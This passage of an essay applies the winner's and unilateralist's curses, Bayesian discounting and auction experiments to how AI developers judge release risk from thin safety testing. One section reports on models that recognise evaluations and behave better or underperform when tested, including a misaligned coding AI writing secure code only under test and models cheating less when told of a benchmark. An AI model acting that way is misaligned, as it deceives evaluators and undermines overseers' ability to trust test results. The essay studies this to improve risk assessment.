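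Gelman and Price tried something similar with the counties, ranking them by the probability that the true level exceeded the overall average by a chosen margin. With a margin of 1.5 times τ, a county's sample size made almost no difference. They still advised against the method, because the margin that works depends on the data set and has no scientific meaning of its own.

### Allowing for the others' silence

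A developer that has discounted its own evidence correctly still faces the unilateralist's curse. Its decision makes a difference only if nobody else goes ahead. If it is the only one that wants to, everyone else has looked at the same question and reached a less favourable answer. Bostrom and colleagues argue that a rational actor should take this into account before acting, just as a sensible auction bidder offers less than the prize seems worth.

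They work out how much caution this requires when the prior is centred on 0, and both the prior and every actor's noise have a standard deviation of 1. Each of N actors goes ahead if its raw estimate exceeds a common threshold T. The best threshold is the one that maximises the expected value of what the group does:

T_opt = the T that maximises ∫ V P(V) [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

Here P(V) is the prior probability density of a true value V, F is the distribution of errors as before, and the term in square brackets is the probability that at least one estimate exceeds T. The best threshold is 0 for a single actor. Bostrom and colleagues find that it rises to 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

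The two-actor case shows where the number comes from. An actor with a raw estimate of 0.54 first discounts it by half, to 0.27. It then reasons that its choice matters only if the other actor's estimate also fell below 0.54, which lowers its own estimate by another 0.27, to zero. At zero it is indifferent about going ahead, so going ahead with a lower raw estimate would be a mistake.

(The formula that Bostrom and colleagues print for this reasoning in their working paper conditions only on having the highest estimate, without fixing what that estimate is. As it stands, that teaches an actor nothing, because each of N equally noisy actors is highest one time in N whatever the true value. The thresholds don't depend on this step.)

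With four actors and a release worth −1, discounting weak evidence cuts the chance that somebody goes ahead from 50% to 9%. But the group also misses a release worth +1 about 6% of the time, while actors with a threshold of 0 would almost never miss it.

When noise is unequal, the developer with the worst evidence needs the biggest correction. Suppose the noisy developer in the group of five has a raw estimate of +3. With a prior centred on 0, it discounts this to +0.6 and would like to go ahead. If it then takes into account that the four careful developers, each with a threshold of 0, have declined, its estimate falls to about −0.8. Even a raw estimate of +12 would end up below zero. A careful developer with a raw estimate of +0.5, discounted to +0.4, should lower its estimate only to about +0.3 on learning that the noisy developer has declined.

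*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* asks what happens when everybody does this. It applies a result about juries from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998). Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote matters only if all the other jurors vote to convict, and this may persuade a juror with private doubts to convict too. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that requiring unanimity can therefore make wrongful convictions more likely, and that the risk can grow with the size of the jury.

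In the essay's version, several scientists must each decide whether to publish a paper that could do harm. Publication is as likely to be good as bad, and each scientist has a private impression that is right with probability p. Suppose there are five scientists, p is 75%, and each would publish if their own impression were favourable. A scientist with a favourable impression can infer that if nobody else publishes, the other four all had unfavourable ones. One favourable and four unfavourable impressions put the odds at 27 to 1 against publication, so the scientist should stay silent. But if all five would stay silent whatever their impressions, the others' silence is no evidence of what they think, and each scientist should trust their own impression.

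Scientists can escape this loop if those with a favourable impression publish only some of the time, about 15% when there are fifteen scientists. The essay's formulas imply that a harmful paper then comes out 43% of the time, compared with 99% if all fifteen follow their impressions, and that a beneficial paper stays unpublished 18% of the time. These rational scientists do much better than scientists who all follow their impressions, but slightly worse than one scientist deciding alone, who would be wrong 25% of the time. A majority vote among the fifteen would be wrong only 2% of the time.

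Rationality weakens the curse but doesn't remove it. The essay presents this result as a correction to how people talk about the curse, since Bostrom and colleagues had already made much of the argument. This doesn't establish that people reason this way, but in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), many participants under a unanimity rule did vote against their private information.

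The scientists in this model all decide at once, so they have to imagine that others might be holding back. An AI developer that enters late can often see what others have done. When Z.ai decided to publish GLM-5.3's weights, Anthropic had already announced that it was holding back a comparable model. But a refusal to publish is weaker evidence than the scientists' model suggests. A company that sells access to its models has commercial reasons to keep the weights private even if it thinks publication would be harmless, so a late entrant can't infer a rival's risk estimate from its refusal alone.

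### Knowing one's own noise

All of these corrections require a developer to know how noisy its own estimates are. To discount, it must know σ, μ and τ. To use the thresholds that Bostrom and colleagues calculated, it must also know how many others could act, how noisy they are, whether their errors are independent, and whether they follow the same strategy. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* likewise treats the selector who discounts perfectly as an ideal benchmark, because real decision-makers are often unaware that they judge some groups less precisely than others.

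Suppose the developer with noise of 2 believes its noise is 0.5. It will give its evidence a weight of 80% instead of 20%, and its discounted estimates will have a spread of 1.79. That is four times what it should be and twice the spread of a developer whose noise really is 0.5. The noisiest developer again holds the most extreme estimates, even though everyone believes they are discounting properly. It can avoid this without knowing its noise exactly, because its estimates stop being the more extreme once it believes its noise is at least 1.22, about 61% of the true figure.

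This kind of overconfidence can make decisions worse or better, depending on the developer's prior. With the pessimistic prior of −0.5, it raises the chance that the developer goes ahead with a release worth −1 from 7% to 29%, because a lucky test result can now outweigh the prior. With the optimistic prior, it lowers the chance from 69% to 33%, because the developer gives even poor evidence some weight against its optimism.

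The simplest way for a developer to learn how noisy its risk estimate is would be to run several independent tests and measure how much they disagree. This works badly with few tests, which also make the estimate itself noisier. With four tests, the measured noise will be less than 61% of its true size about 23% of the time. With two tests, this happens about 46% of the time, and with one test there is no disagreement to measure.

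Developers can also compare their past estimates with what happened afterwards, as weather forecasters do every day. But a late entrant may have released only one or two models near the frontier, and if the danger is a rare disaster, nothing will have happened after those releases. The developer would see the same uneventful record whether its estimates were good or merely lucky. Someone also has to keep and review that record, and a safety team of a few people may be fully occupied with testing the next model.

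A simpler remedy is to accept the same share of candidates from each group. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* proves that this always yields better candidates on average than ignoring the difference in noise, and the selector doesn't need to know how large that difference is. In the illustration above, equal shares would raise average quality from 0.70 to 1.11, compared with 1.25 under perfect discounting. But this remedy requires a single selector with authority over both groups, which AI developers do not have.

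Bostrom and colleagues also show that when everyone is equally noisy, letting one arbitrary member (they suggest the tallest) decide for the group does nearly as well as the best threshold, and again nobody needs to know the size of their errors. When noise differs, the result depends heavily on whether that member is a careful developer or the noisy one.

A developer may also know that its evidence is thin but not make this clear. Gelman and Price point out that in a region where officials have sampled few homes, discounting gives every county a similar, nearly average radon estimate. Someone who sees these estimates on a map may conclude that the region is uniform and safe, when some counties may have very high levels. Similarly, a developer that discounts weak evidence in favour of a reassuring prior will publish a low estimate of risk. That estimate may be the most accurate summary of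 what the developer knows, but a reader who sees only the estimate can't tell whether it rests on months of testing or mostly on the prior.

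## Why thin safety testing errs towards reassurance

In the calculations so far, a developer with little evidence was as likely to exaggerate a danger as to understate it. Real safety tests usually err towards understating it. A weak test may fail to draw out a model's ability to write a working exploit, but it will hardly ever get a working exploit from a model that lacks that ability. Thin testing therefore makes risk estimates too low on average, as well as noisier.

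### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that a model either has a dangerous property or doesn't. Each test exposes the property with probability 0.1 if it is there and never raises a false alarm, and the tests are independent. A dangerous model then passes n tests with probability 0.9^n, while a safe one always passes. If the developer's prior probability of danger is q, Bayes' rule gives its risk estimate after n clean tests:

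risk estimate = q × 0.9^n / (q × 0.9^n + 1 − q)

The table uses a prior of 20%.

| Clean tests | Chance that a dangerous model passes them all | Risk estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 5 | 59% | 13% |
| 15 | 21% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.13% |

Five clean tests should barely reassure anyone, whereas fifty should cut the risk estimate to about a hundredth of what it is after five. A developer willing to accept a 5% risk would need 15 clean tests, and one willing to accept 1% would need 31.

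It is a mistake to treat the two clean results as equivalent. Both developers can truthfully announce that testing found no sign of the danger, and readers often lack the figures to tell the announcements apart. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) made a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

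### Optimistic on average

Suppose the developer with five tests treats a clean result as if it came from fifty, and so puts the risk at 0.13%. If 200 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, 118 of those 200 pass its tests, and its risk estimates across all 1,000 models average 8% instead of the correct 20%. The developer with fifty tests passes only one of the 200 dangerous models, and its estimates average 20%.

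If errors are symmetric, a lone unreliable developer has at most a 50% chance of being the most optimistic. With thin testing, the chance can be higher. Suppose five developers test a dangerous model, and each test independently has a 10% chance of revealing the danger. Four developers run fifty tests each and one runs five. The developer that runs five tests will be the only one to miss the danger 58% of the time. That rises to 79% if it runs two tests and 88% if it runs one.

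If the lightly tested developer interprets its test result correctly, its risk estimates are no longer biased on average, because its estimate stays at 13% for every model that passes, including all the safe ones. It is the most pessimistic of the five developers on safe models, but it is still the most optimistic on a dangerous model 58% of the time.

If every developer releases its model after a clean result, the four careful developers between them release a dangerous model 2% of the time, and adding the fifth raises this to 60%. If all five accept at most a 5% risk and interpret their results correctly, the fifth never releases its model after five tests, and the figure stays at 2%.

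AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, consists of 520 prompts that ask for harmful content. By Kaur's calculations, a model that gives a harmful answer to one such prompt in 100 has a 0.5% chance of getting through all 520 without a failure, and a model that does so once in 1,000 has a 59% chance. These are almost exactly the chances that a model that fails one time in ten will pass fifty tests and five tests, respectively. A benchmark large enough to catch a common harm can therefore be too small to catch a rare one reliably. Keeping the chance of a miss below 5% takes 299 prompts if the model fails once in 100 and 2,995 if it fails once in 1,000.

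A developer can avoid overclaiming without running more tests by reporting an upper limit on the failure rate. If n independent trials produce no failures, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 520 prompts without a failure, the limit is 0.57%, or one failure in 174.

Better tests help more than extra tests of the same kind. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign, in which skilled people try to provoke harmful behaviour, that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One unsuccessful campaign gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that test for a one-in-1,000 harm and find none. A small team of good testers could therefore learn more than a large team with a long list of fixed questions. But if a tester sends a hundred prompts and bases each on the last answer, they count as one campaign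 rather than a hundred separate trials.

### Where the model breaks

Developers often write many tests as variations on a few templates, so real tests often fail together. Suppose the fifty tests form two families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family. In the standard statistical model for such clusters, a dangerous model passes all fifty 8% of the time, compared with 0.5% if the tests were independent, and a clean result lowers the risk estimate only to 1.9%.

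Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, partly because the model did badly on tests of stealth and of understanding its own situation (situational awareness). Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They judged the stealth tests less independent than their number suggested and the situational awareness tests narrow. They concluded that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack them in use.

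Running more tests also produces more false alarms. If each test flags a safe model 2% of the time, a developer running fifty tests gets at least one false alarm on 64% of safe models, and has to investigate every alarm or start ignoring them. If the false-alarm rate equals the detection rate of 10%, the tests can't distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. A developer running five tests will still be more optimistic than one running fifty, but no worse informed.

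Testers can easily check a false alarm about a model's abilities by running the exploit again. Behaviour is harder to judge. A model might misbehave in a test because it takes the scenario for a game, and *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* cites a study by Rajamanoharan and Nanda titled *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*.

The model also fails if the tests miss some kinds of danger entirely. If 30% of dangerous models are dangerous only in ways that no test covers, the risk estimate should be 15% after five clean tests and 7% after fifty, and more tests of the same kind will never bring it much below 7%. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls listing every AI hazard infeasible, because people discover new abilities and risks only by testing a system under conditions like those of deployment. Kaur compared two benchmarks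 with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmarks therefore differ from ordinary use, though they may still resemble what attackers ask.

### What stronger elicitation uncovers

The chance that a test exposes a danger depends on the tester's effort as well as on the model. If that chance falls from 10% to 5% per test, a dangerous model's chance of passing all fifty tests rises from 0.5% to 8%. Several groups have measured how much of a model's ability testers miss when they make a weak effort.

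*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested an openly available coding model on 36 hacking exercises from a competition for high-school students. The researchers used eight GPU-hours, a small amount of computing, to improve the system and raised its score by more than 40% over the baseline without outside help.

If a model refuses to answer, a test can miss its ability entirely. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI was preparing to publish. On one set of written biology questions, the model scored zero because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had trained to show as much biological ability as possible scored above human experts. But that version still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures,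 and worse overall than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. The comparison with o3 contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

More recent measurements concern how much computing a tester allows per attempt, counted in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so most of the expense comes from running the many tasks and repeats needed for a reliable estimate.

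AISI's *More compute, more capability* later extended the work to other fields and expressed the gap as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models on hacking tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra computing than older ones, so a developer that keeps its test budget fixed will underestimate each new model by more than the last.

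Small changes to a test can also affect the result. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of real software flaws, doubling the spending limit from $5 to $10 per task raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 11.0% to 19.2%. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, in which the method of eliciting a model's abilities mattered much more on some tasks than the choice of model version.

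Giving a model more compute does not always raise its score. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a far larger token budget brought one model negligible gains on a hacking benchmark. AISI found that every model reached its ceiling on a set of health questions within the usual budget, and suggests that more compute helps most where a model can check its own work. Testers can confirm a ceiling only by raising the budget and seeing that the score does not rise, so *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish a curve of scores against compute instead of a single score.

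Even a careful developer has no obvious point at which to stop testing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that there will always be another way to improve a model's performance, and leaves open how much effort is appropriate. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes treating test results as lower bounds and keeping a safety margin above them. The developer that put the least effort into testing would need the widest margin.

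### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, any number of tests can fail to reveal how it behaves otherwise. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes code. An evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it would deliberately write insecure code, and assumes that a misaligned AI would do so 1% of the time. After 1,000 clean tests, the evaluator's estimate of the chance of misalignment falls below 1 in 20,000.

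But an AI that can tell tests from real use could write secure code in all 1,000 tests and insecure code afterwards, as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions only when their software detected a test. If every misaligned AI could do this, a clean result would leave the evaluator's estimate of misalignment at 50%. Even if only one in ten could, the chance of misalignment after 1,000 clean tests would be about 1 in 11.

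A model can look safer than it is if it underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities or acts more honestly and cooperatively than usual on a test of behaviour. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes both forms of this problem.

There is good evidence that models recognise tests. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues examined the internal activity of 15 models and found that the ability to distinguish tests from deployment grew steadily with size (*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*). *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from mentioning being tested in 20% of one set of scenarios to 80% during the later stages of training. Those scenarios were very similar to some that Anthropic had used in training.

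Late entrants' models can also recognize safety tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such recognition to nearly the American level within a few months.

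Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is harder to establish, and *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for distinguishing between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which suppressing a model's signs of recognition was associated with more misaligned behaviour, though it remains unclear whether one caused the other. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes another experiment, in which researchers asked ten mostly older models to follow a rule that conflicted with some value, such as sympathy. Compliance was 5 to 50 percentage points higher, depending on the model, when the models were told that someone might monitor their answers.

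A tentative test from November 2026 suggests that the newest models may respond more strongly than their predecessors to being told that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a behaviour benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other models across peralice's benchmark, yet it exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming task about as readily as Claude Opus 5.5. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice withdrew the post's original title after a reader's comment.

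Evaluators have begun to withhold verdicts when models recognize that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe.

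When models can recognise tests, the evidence weakens most for the developer that tests the most. If one dangerous model in ten recognised every test and hid the danger, the correct risk estimate would be 14% instead of 13% after five clean tests, and 2.5% instead of 0.13% after fifty. The developer that ran fifty tests would still be better informed than the one that ran five, but by a much smaller margin than one would expect from the number of tests.

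## Poorly informed bidders and forecasters in experiments and markets

A developer that has run only a few tests can still decide well if it knows how little it learned from them and demands a larger margin before going ahead. Economists have studied how poorly informed people behave, mostly in auctions prone to the winner's curse. The winner of such an auction pays for its own mistake and soon learns how large it was, unlike a developer that releases a harmful model.

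### How novices lose money

*Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) describes an early experiment in which Bazerman and Samuelson asked MBA students to bid for the value of four jars of coins or paper clips. Each jar was worth $8, which the students didn't know. Their estimates averaged only $5.13, but a few students overestimated by so much that the average winning bid was $10.01, about $2 more than a jar was worth.

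The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. Less confident students bid only slightly less, three cents for each extra dollar in the width of their range. But winning bids were higher when the winner was less certain and when there were more bidders. This fits the idea that noisy estimates determine who goes ahead, though a handful of highly inflated bids had a large effect on the average. The students also had no chance to learn from one auction before the next.

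Kagel and Levin's own experiments gave bidders that chance. In each auction the experimenters picked a true value at random and gave every bidder a private signal, a number equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed distance ε of the true value, and everyone knew ε. The highest bidder earned the true value minus its bid. Afterwards, the experimenters showed everyone all the bids, all the signals and the true value. Bidders started with some cash, and those who lost it all had to stop.

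Although each signal is right on average, the highest of n signals is too high by an average of ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). With four bidders and an ε of $12, this is $7.20, so a bidder who expects to win when its signal is the highest must bid $7.20 below that signal just to break even. With seven bidders, it must bid $9 below.

Novices did not reduce their bids nearly enough. In their first nine auctions, after two or three practice rounds, winners lost $2.57 on average, whereas bidders who fully allowed for the curse and for each other's strategies would have gained $1.90. About 82% of the highest bids were above the break-even level, and about 40% of the participants went bankrupt. Even construction executives, who bid for contracts as part of their work, made similar mistakes in a version where the lowest offer won a contract.

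### One bidder who knows the answer

In those auctions everybody's information was equally good. In *Common Value Auctions with Insider Information*, Kagel and Levin (1999) instead told one randomly chosen bidder in each auction, the insider, the true value. The other bidders, the outsiders, received noisy signals as before. The outsiders knew there was an insider, and the insider did not know the outsiders' signals.

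If everyone bid their estimate, the insider would rarely win. An outsider's signal is as likely to be too high as too low, so at least one signal exceeds the true value seven times in eight with three outsiders, and 63 times in 64 with six. Kagel and Levin thought the outsiders might still be more careful than bidders facing equally informed rivals, since people know to be wary of a used-car salesman who knows more than they do.

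The table compares novices with very experienced bidders, who had taken part in at least two earlier sessions. It covers auctions with four bidders and an ε of $12.

| | Novices (23 auctions) | Very experienced bidders (54 auctions) |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions won by an outsider | 65% | 54% |
| Outsider's average profit when it won | −$1.40 | +$0.65 |
| Insider's average profit when it won | +$2.74 | +$3.30 |
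| Average gap between the highest outsider bid and that bidder's signal | $6.00 | $10.05 |
| Highest outsider bids too high to be profitable on average | 65% | 9% |

The novices' reduction of $6 would have been just enough to break even against the other two outsiders. But the insider also bid, on average $2.25 below the true value. An outsider usually had to bid more than that to win, and so made either a small profit or a loss. The insider won many of the auctions in which outsiders had underestimated the prize, leaving the outsiders to win those in which one of them had overestimated it.

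Novices did worse still with seven bidders and an ε of $6. The highest outsider bid should have been at least $4.29 below that bidder's signal, but it was on average 61 cents above it. Outsiders won all nine of these auctions against insiders who knew exactly what the prize was worth, and lost an average of $3.68 each time. Kagel and Levin found no significant difference between the bidding of novice outsiders, who had been told that a rival was better informed, and that of novices with equally informed rivals.

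With a lot of practice, outsiders bid much further below their signals, won less often and roughly broke even. Their profit of 65 cents was too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. They were still at a disadvantage, but they now missed chances to profit instead of losing money. In auctions with four bidders and an ε of $18, experienced outsiders made 87 cents per win, compared with $3.82 for experienced bidders when there was no insider.

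Bidders did not easily transfer what they learned. In an earlier experiment, bidders with some practice made an average profit of $4.32 in groups of three or four. In groups of six or seven, the same people needed to reduce their bids more, but they bid more aggressively and lost an average of 54 cents. Kagel and Levin conclude that the bidders had adjusted to a particular situation without learning the general principle.

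Even the most experienced bidders stopped improving too soon. Kagel and Levin (2008) report in *Auctions* that these bidders earned less than half the profit available to bidders who allowed fully for the winner's curse. Their best response to rivals' overbidding would have won them only half as many auctions. Each bidder saw only a few results, which varied too much for them to learn this and sometimes made higher bids look better. Bidders had learned to avoid losses by losing money, so once they were making money they had little reason to change and not much left to learn from.

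### When the unknown is a probability

A developer worried about a catastrophe is uncertain about its probability, whereas Kagel and Levin's bidders were uncertain about a sum of money. Ngangoué and Schotter (2022) tested whether this difference matters in *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle*. In one of their examples, a buyer who wants farmland for a shopping centre knows what the land will be worth if the state builds a highway nearby, but not whether the state will build one.

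In the main experiment, 107 students bid in groups of four for lottery tickets that paid either a fixed number of credits or nothing. Some students knew the chance of a payout but not its size, and others knew the size but not the chance. Each student received a signal within 4 or 8 points of the unknown number. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, since a 60% chance of 50 credits is worth as much on average as a 50% chance of 60 credits.

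When the size of the payout was unknown, the students bid on average 13.6 credits more than the ticket was worth according to their own signals. When the chance of a payout was unknown, they bid about 4 credits less than that worth. Winners lost an average of 24 credits (about $4) when the size was unknown and 10 credits ($1.67) when the chance was unknown, so the winner's curse was weaker in the second case but did not disappear.

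Part of this gap arose because winning was weaker evidence of having the highest signal when the chance was unknown, so bidders needed to allow for it less, not because they reasoned better. Winning raised the likelihood that a bidder had the highest signal from 19% to 36% when the size was unknown, but only from 24% to 28% when the chance was unknown, because bids followed signals less closely. Ngangoué and Schotter also excluded 13 students from the unknown-chance version and three from the other for repeatedly bidding more than a ticket could ever pay, though they still found a substantial difference with everyone included.

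Ngangoué and Schotter then asked a separate group of 104 students to price the same tickets without competitors. These students valued both kinds of ticket at close to their true worth, 2.4 credits too high when the size of the payout was unknown and 1.8 too low when the chance of winning was unknown. Competition had added about 11 credits to bids when the size was unknown but had hardly affected bids when the chance was unknown. In a further experiment, students who had been bidding in auctions systematically overestimated what a ticket would pay if the size was unknown, an optimism caused by competition.

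A release decision involves both kinds of unknown. The chance of a catastrophe is a probability, while the revenue from a release and the benefit to its users are values. If developers behave like these students, competition would distort their estimates of the benefits more than their estimates of the danger. A developer could then judge the danger realistically and still overestimate the net value of a release.

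This is weak evidence that developers will judge catastrophe well. The unknown chances in the experiment ranged from 10% to 90%, and a signal that may be wrong by four percentage points is nearly useless for distinguishing a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. The chances were also of winning something rather than of causing harm. Ngangoué and Schotter revealed the true chance after every auction, which nobody will do for a developer. The damage a catastrophe would do is itself an uncertain value, and no one has tested whether competition makes people underestimate it.

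### Oil leases beside a known deposit

Oil auctions offer a test with much larger stakes. Between 1959 and 1969, the US government auctioned drilling rights to tracts of seabed off Louisiana and Texas. Some lay next to tracts where companies had already found oil or gas. In *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information* (1988), Hendricks and Porter used records of bids, drilling and production to work out what 114 of these neighboring tracts were worth.

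Hendricks and Porter use "neighbours" to mean companies that owned an adjacent tract. These companies had information from their own drilling, while others had only seismic surveys and whatever they could observe of production next door. Hendricks and Porter checked whether the neighbours knew more by testing how well each group's bids predicted a tract's profitability. Combined with public facts about the tract, the neighbours' bids explained 64% of the variation in profitability, and the other companies' bids explained 15%.

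(Hendricks and Porter conclude that the other companies' bids added nothing significant to what the neighbours' bids already revealed. Their test statistic is 3.22, which they compare with a critical value of 3.71, but the standard 5% value for a test of this kind is about 2.2. The other companies may therefore have had some useful information of their own, like the outsiders in the laboratory.)

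The less informed companies were cautious. Winners of tracts beside known deposits made an average net profit of $4.6 million in 1972 dollars, compared with $1.2 million for tracts in areas where nobody had drilled. Yet the more profitable tracts attracted fewer bidders, an average of 2.7 compared with 3.5. Neighbours bid on 83% of the 114 tracts beside known deposits and won 62% of those they bid on. Other companies bid on 68% of the 114. When only neighbours bid, the winners made an average net profit of $6.8 million.

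The other companies made almost exactly zero profit on average. They lost money on the 19 tracts where no neighbour bid and made money where they outbid a neighbour. A neighbour that did not bid had probably learned from its own drilling that the tract was poor, so a company that won without competition from a neighbour had usually won a tract that the best-informed company did not want.

The economic theory that Hendricks and Porter tested predicts that poorly informed companies will bid often enough to stop neighbours from always offering the minimum price, and cautiously enough to break even on average. If neighbours knew that nobody else would bid, they could offer the minimum every time, and an outsider could then profit by bidding slightly more. The poorly informed companies' bidding roughly matched the theory's prediction.

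Better information was only part of the reason for the neighbours' profits. Seventy-four of the tracts had more than one neighbour, and if these neighbours had competed, they should have bid away most of their advantage. More than one neighbour bid on only 16 of those tracts. Joint bidding was legal, and Hendricks and Porter think the neighbours coordinated.

The wider oil industry has a worse record. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three petroleum engineers, claimed that oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases year after year because the winners overestimated what they were buying. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau later found average losses in early auctions with seven or more bidders. Their preferred explanation was that companies had expected fewer rivals, which would leave even a careful bidder with too small a margin. On the 114 tracts, the company next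 door was an obvious expert, and it may be easier to allow for a known expert than for an unknown number of equally ignorant rivals. But knowing that they faced an expert did not help the novices in Kagel and Levin's experiment.

### Forecasters who called the extreme

Forecasters publish all their estimates, whereas an auction records a bad estimate only when somebody acts on it. Researchers can therefore compare the few successes that made a forecaster famous with their other predictions. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, summarises how he and Fang tested their argument about extreme predictions on experts' forecasts of interest rates and inflation for *The Wall Street Journal*. The forecasters who stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. Those who got one or two unusual predictions spectacularly right gained a reputation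 for insight, though they were wrong more often than right.

Denrell and Fang also found data consistent with their model in two laboratory experiments. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, the mechanism is that people who overreact to signals make more extreme calls.

An employer who judges forecasters only by the extreme events they foresaw can end up hiring a worse forecaster who overreacts to evidence. Suppose two forecasters see the same evidence, and its noise equals the spread of the true outcomes. The first discounts the evidence by half, as the formula for weak evidence requires, while the second takes it at face value. The second correctly predicts 64% of outcomes more than two standard deviations above average, and the first only 6%. But the second forecaster's typical error is 41% larger, and only 18% of the second's extreme predictions come true,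 compared with 61% of the first's.

The second forecaster makes the same mistake as a noisy developer that overestimates how good its tests are. It overreacts to bad news as readily as to good, so it is not an optimist.

The field data cover only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. A post on the investors' site Daily Speculations asks why Denrell and Fang did not use more, or more recent, data, suggests that they may have chosen a convenient period, and objects to their unfamiliar measure of forecasting skill. Three years contain only about twelve quarters and few independent surprises, so one lucky or unlucky call on interest rates could make a forecaster look skilled or foolish throughout. The laboratory results do not depend on the choice of period, which makes deliberate selection a less likely explanation, but they do not measure how large the effect is among professionals.

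The forecasters are therefore weaker evidence than the bidders, but they also show how an audience reacts, which the auctions do not. A novice bidder who overestimated a prize publicly lost money, whereas a forecaster whose wild prediction happened to come true won admirers.

### Learning from losses

The experienced outsiders in the laboratory and the less informed oil companies both ended up bidding cautiously and roughly breaking even. Because the two designs are so different, their agreement is good evidence that people can learn to allow for poor information. The novices already knew they were at a disadvantage, so the others must have learned from something other than that knowledge.

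The oil companies most likely learned to bid well from repeated, visible and costly mistakes. Between 1954 and 1969, they bought over a thousand offshore tracts in areas where no one had drilled. They paid each winning bid when the government awarded the tract, and drilling then showed what they had bought. They lost the lease if they did no exploratory work within five years. Neither study tests whether these conditions, rather than the companies' wealth or expert staff, made the difference. Hendricks and Porter suggest only that well-financed bidders with experience in these auctions could plausibly find strategies close to the best ones.

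Even oil companies could fail to learn or apply these lessons. Kagel and Levin mention that staff often changed jobs before anyone knew whether their bids had been profitable. They also repeat a story from a geologist at a major oil company, which won very few auctions after its bidding department began to cut its bids further below the geologists' estimates. The geologists wanted to drill, so they raised their estimates, which weakened the bidding department's safety margin.

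Few of these conditions hold for a developer judging a harm that is rare, shared and possibly irreversible. Frontier releases are infrequent, and each model differs from the last. If bidders who had learned to cope with three rivals could not cope with six, a developer's experience with weaker models may not prepare it for a stronger one.

A developer that underestimated the risk would also be unlikely to find out. If each release carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe and a developer believed the chance was zero, it would still get through twenty releases without a catastrophe 98% of the time. The business lost by being too cautious would be much easier to see, because a rival would release a similar model, win customers and cause no disaster. Everyone in the laboratory saw the overconfident winner lose money, but a careful developer would see an overconfident rival succeed and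 might conclude that its own estimate had been too pessimistic.

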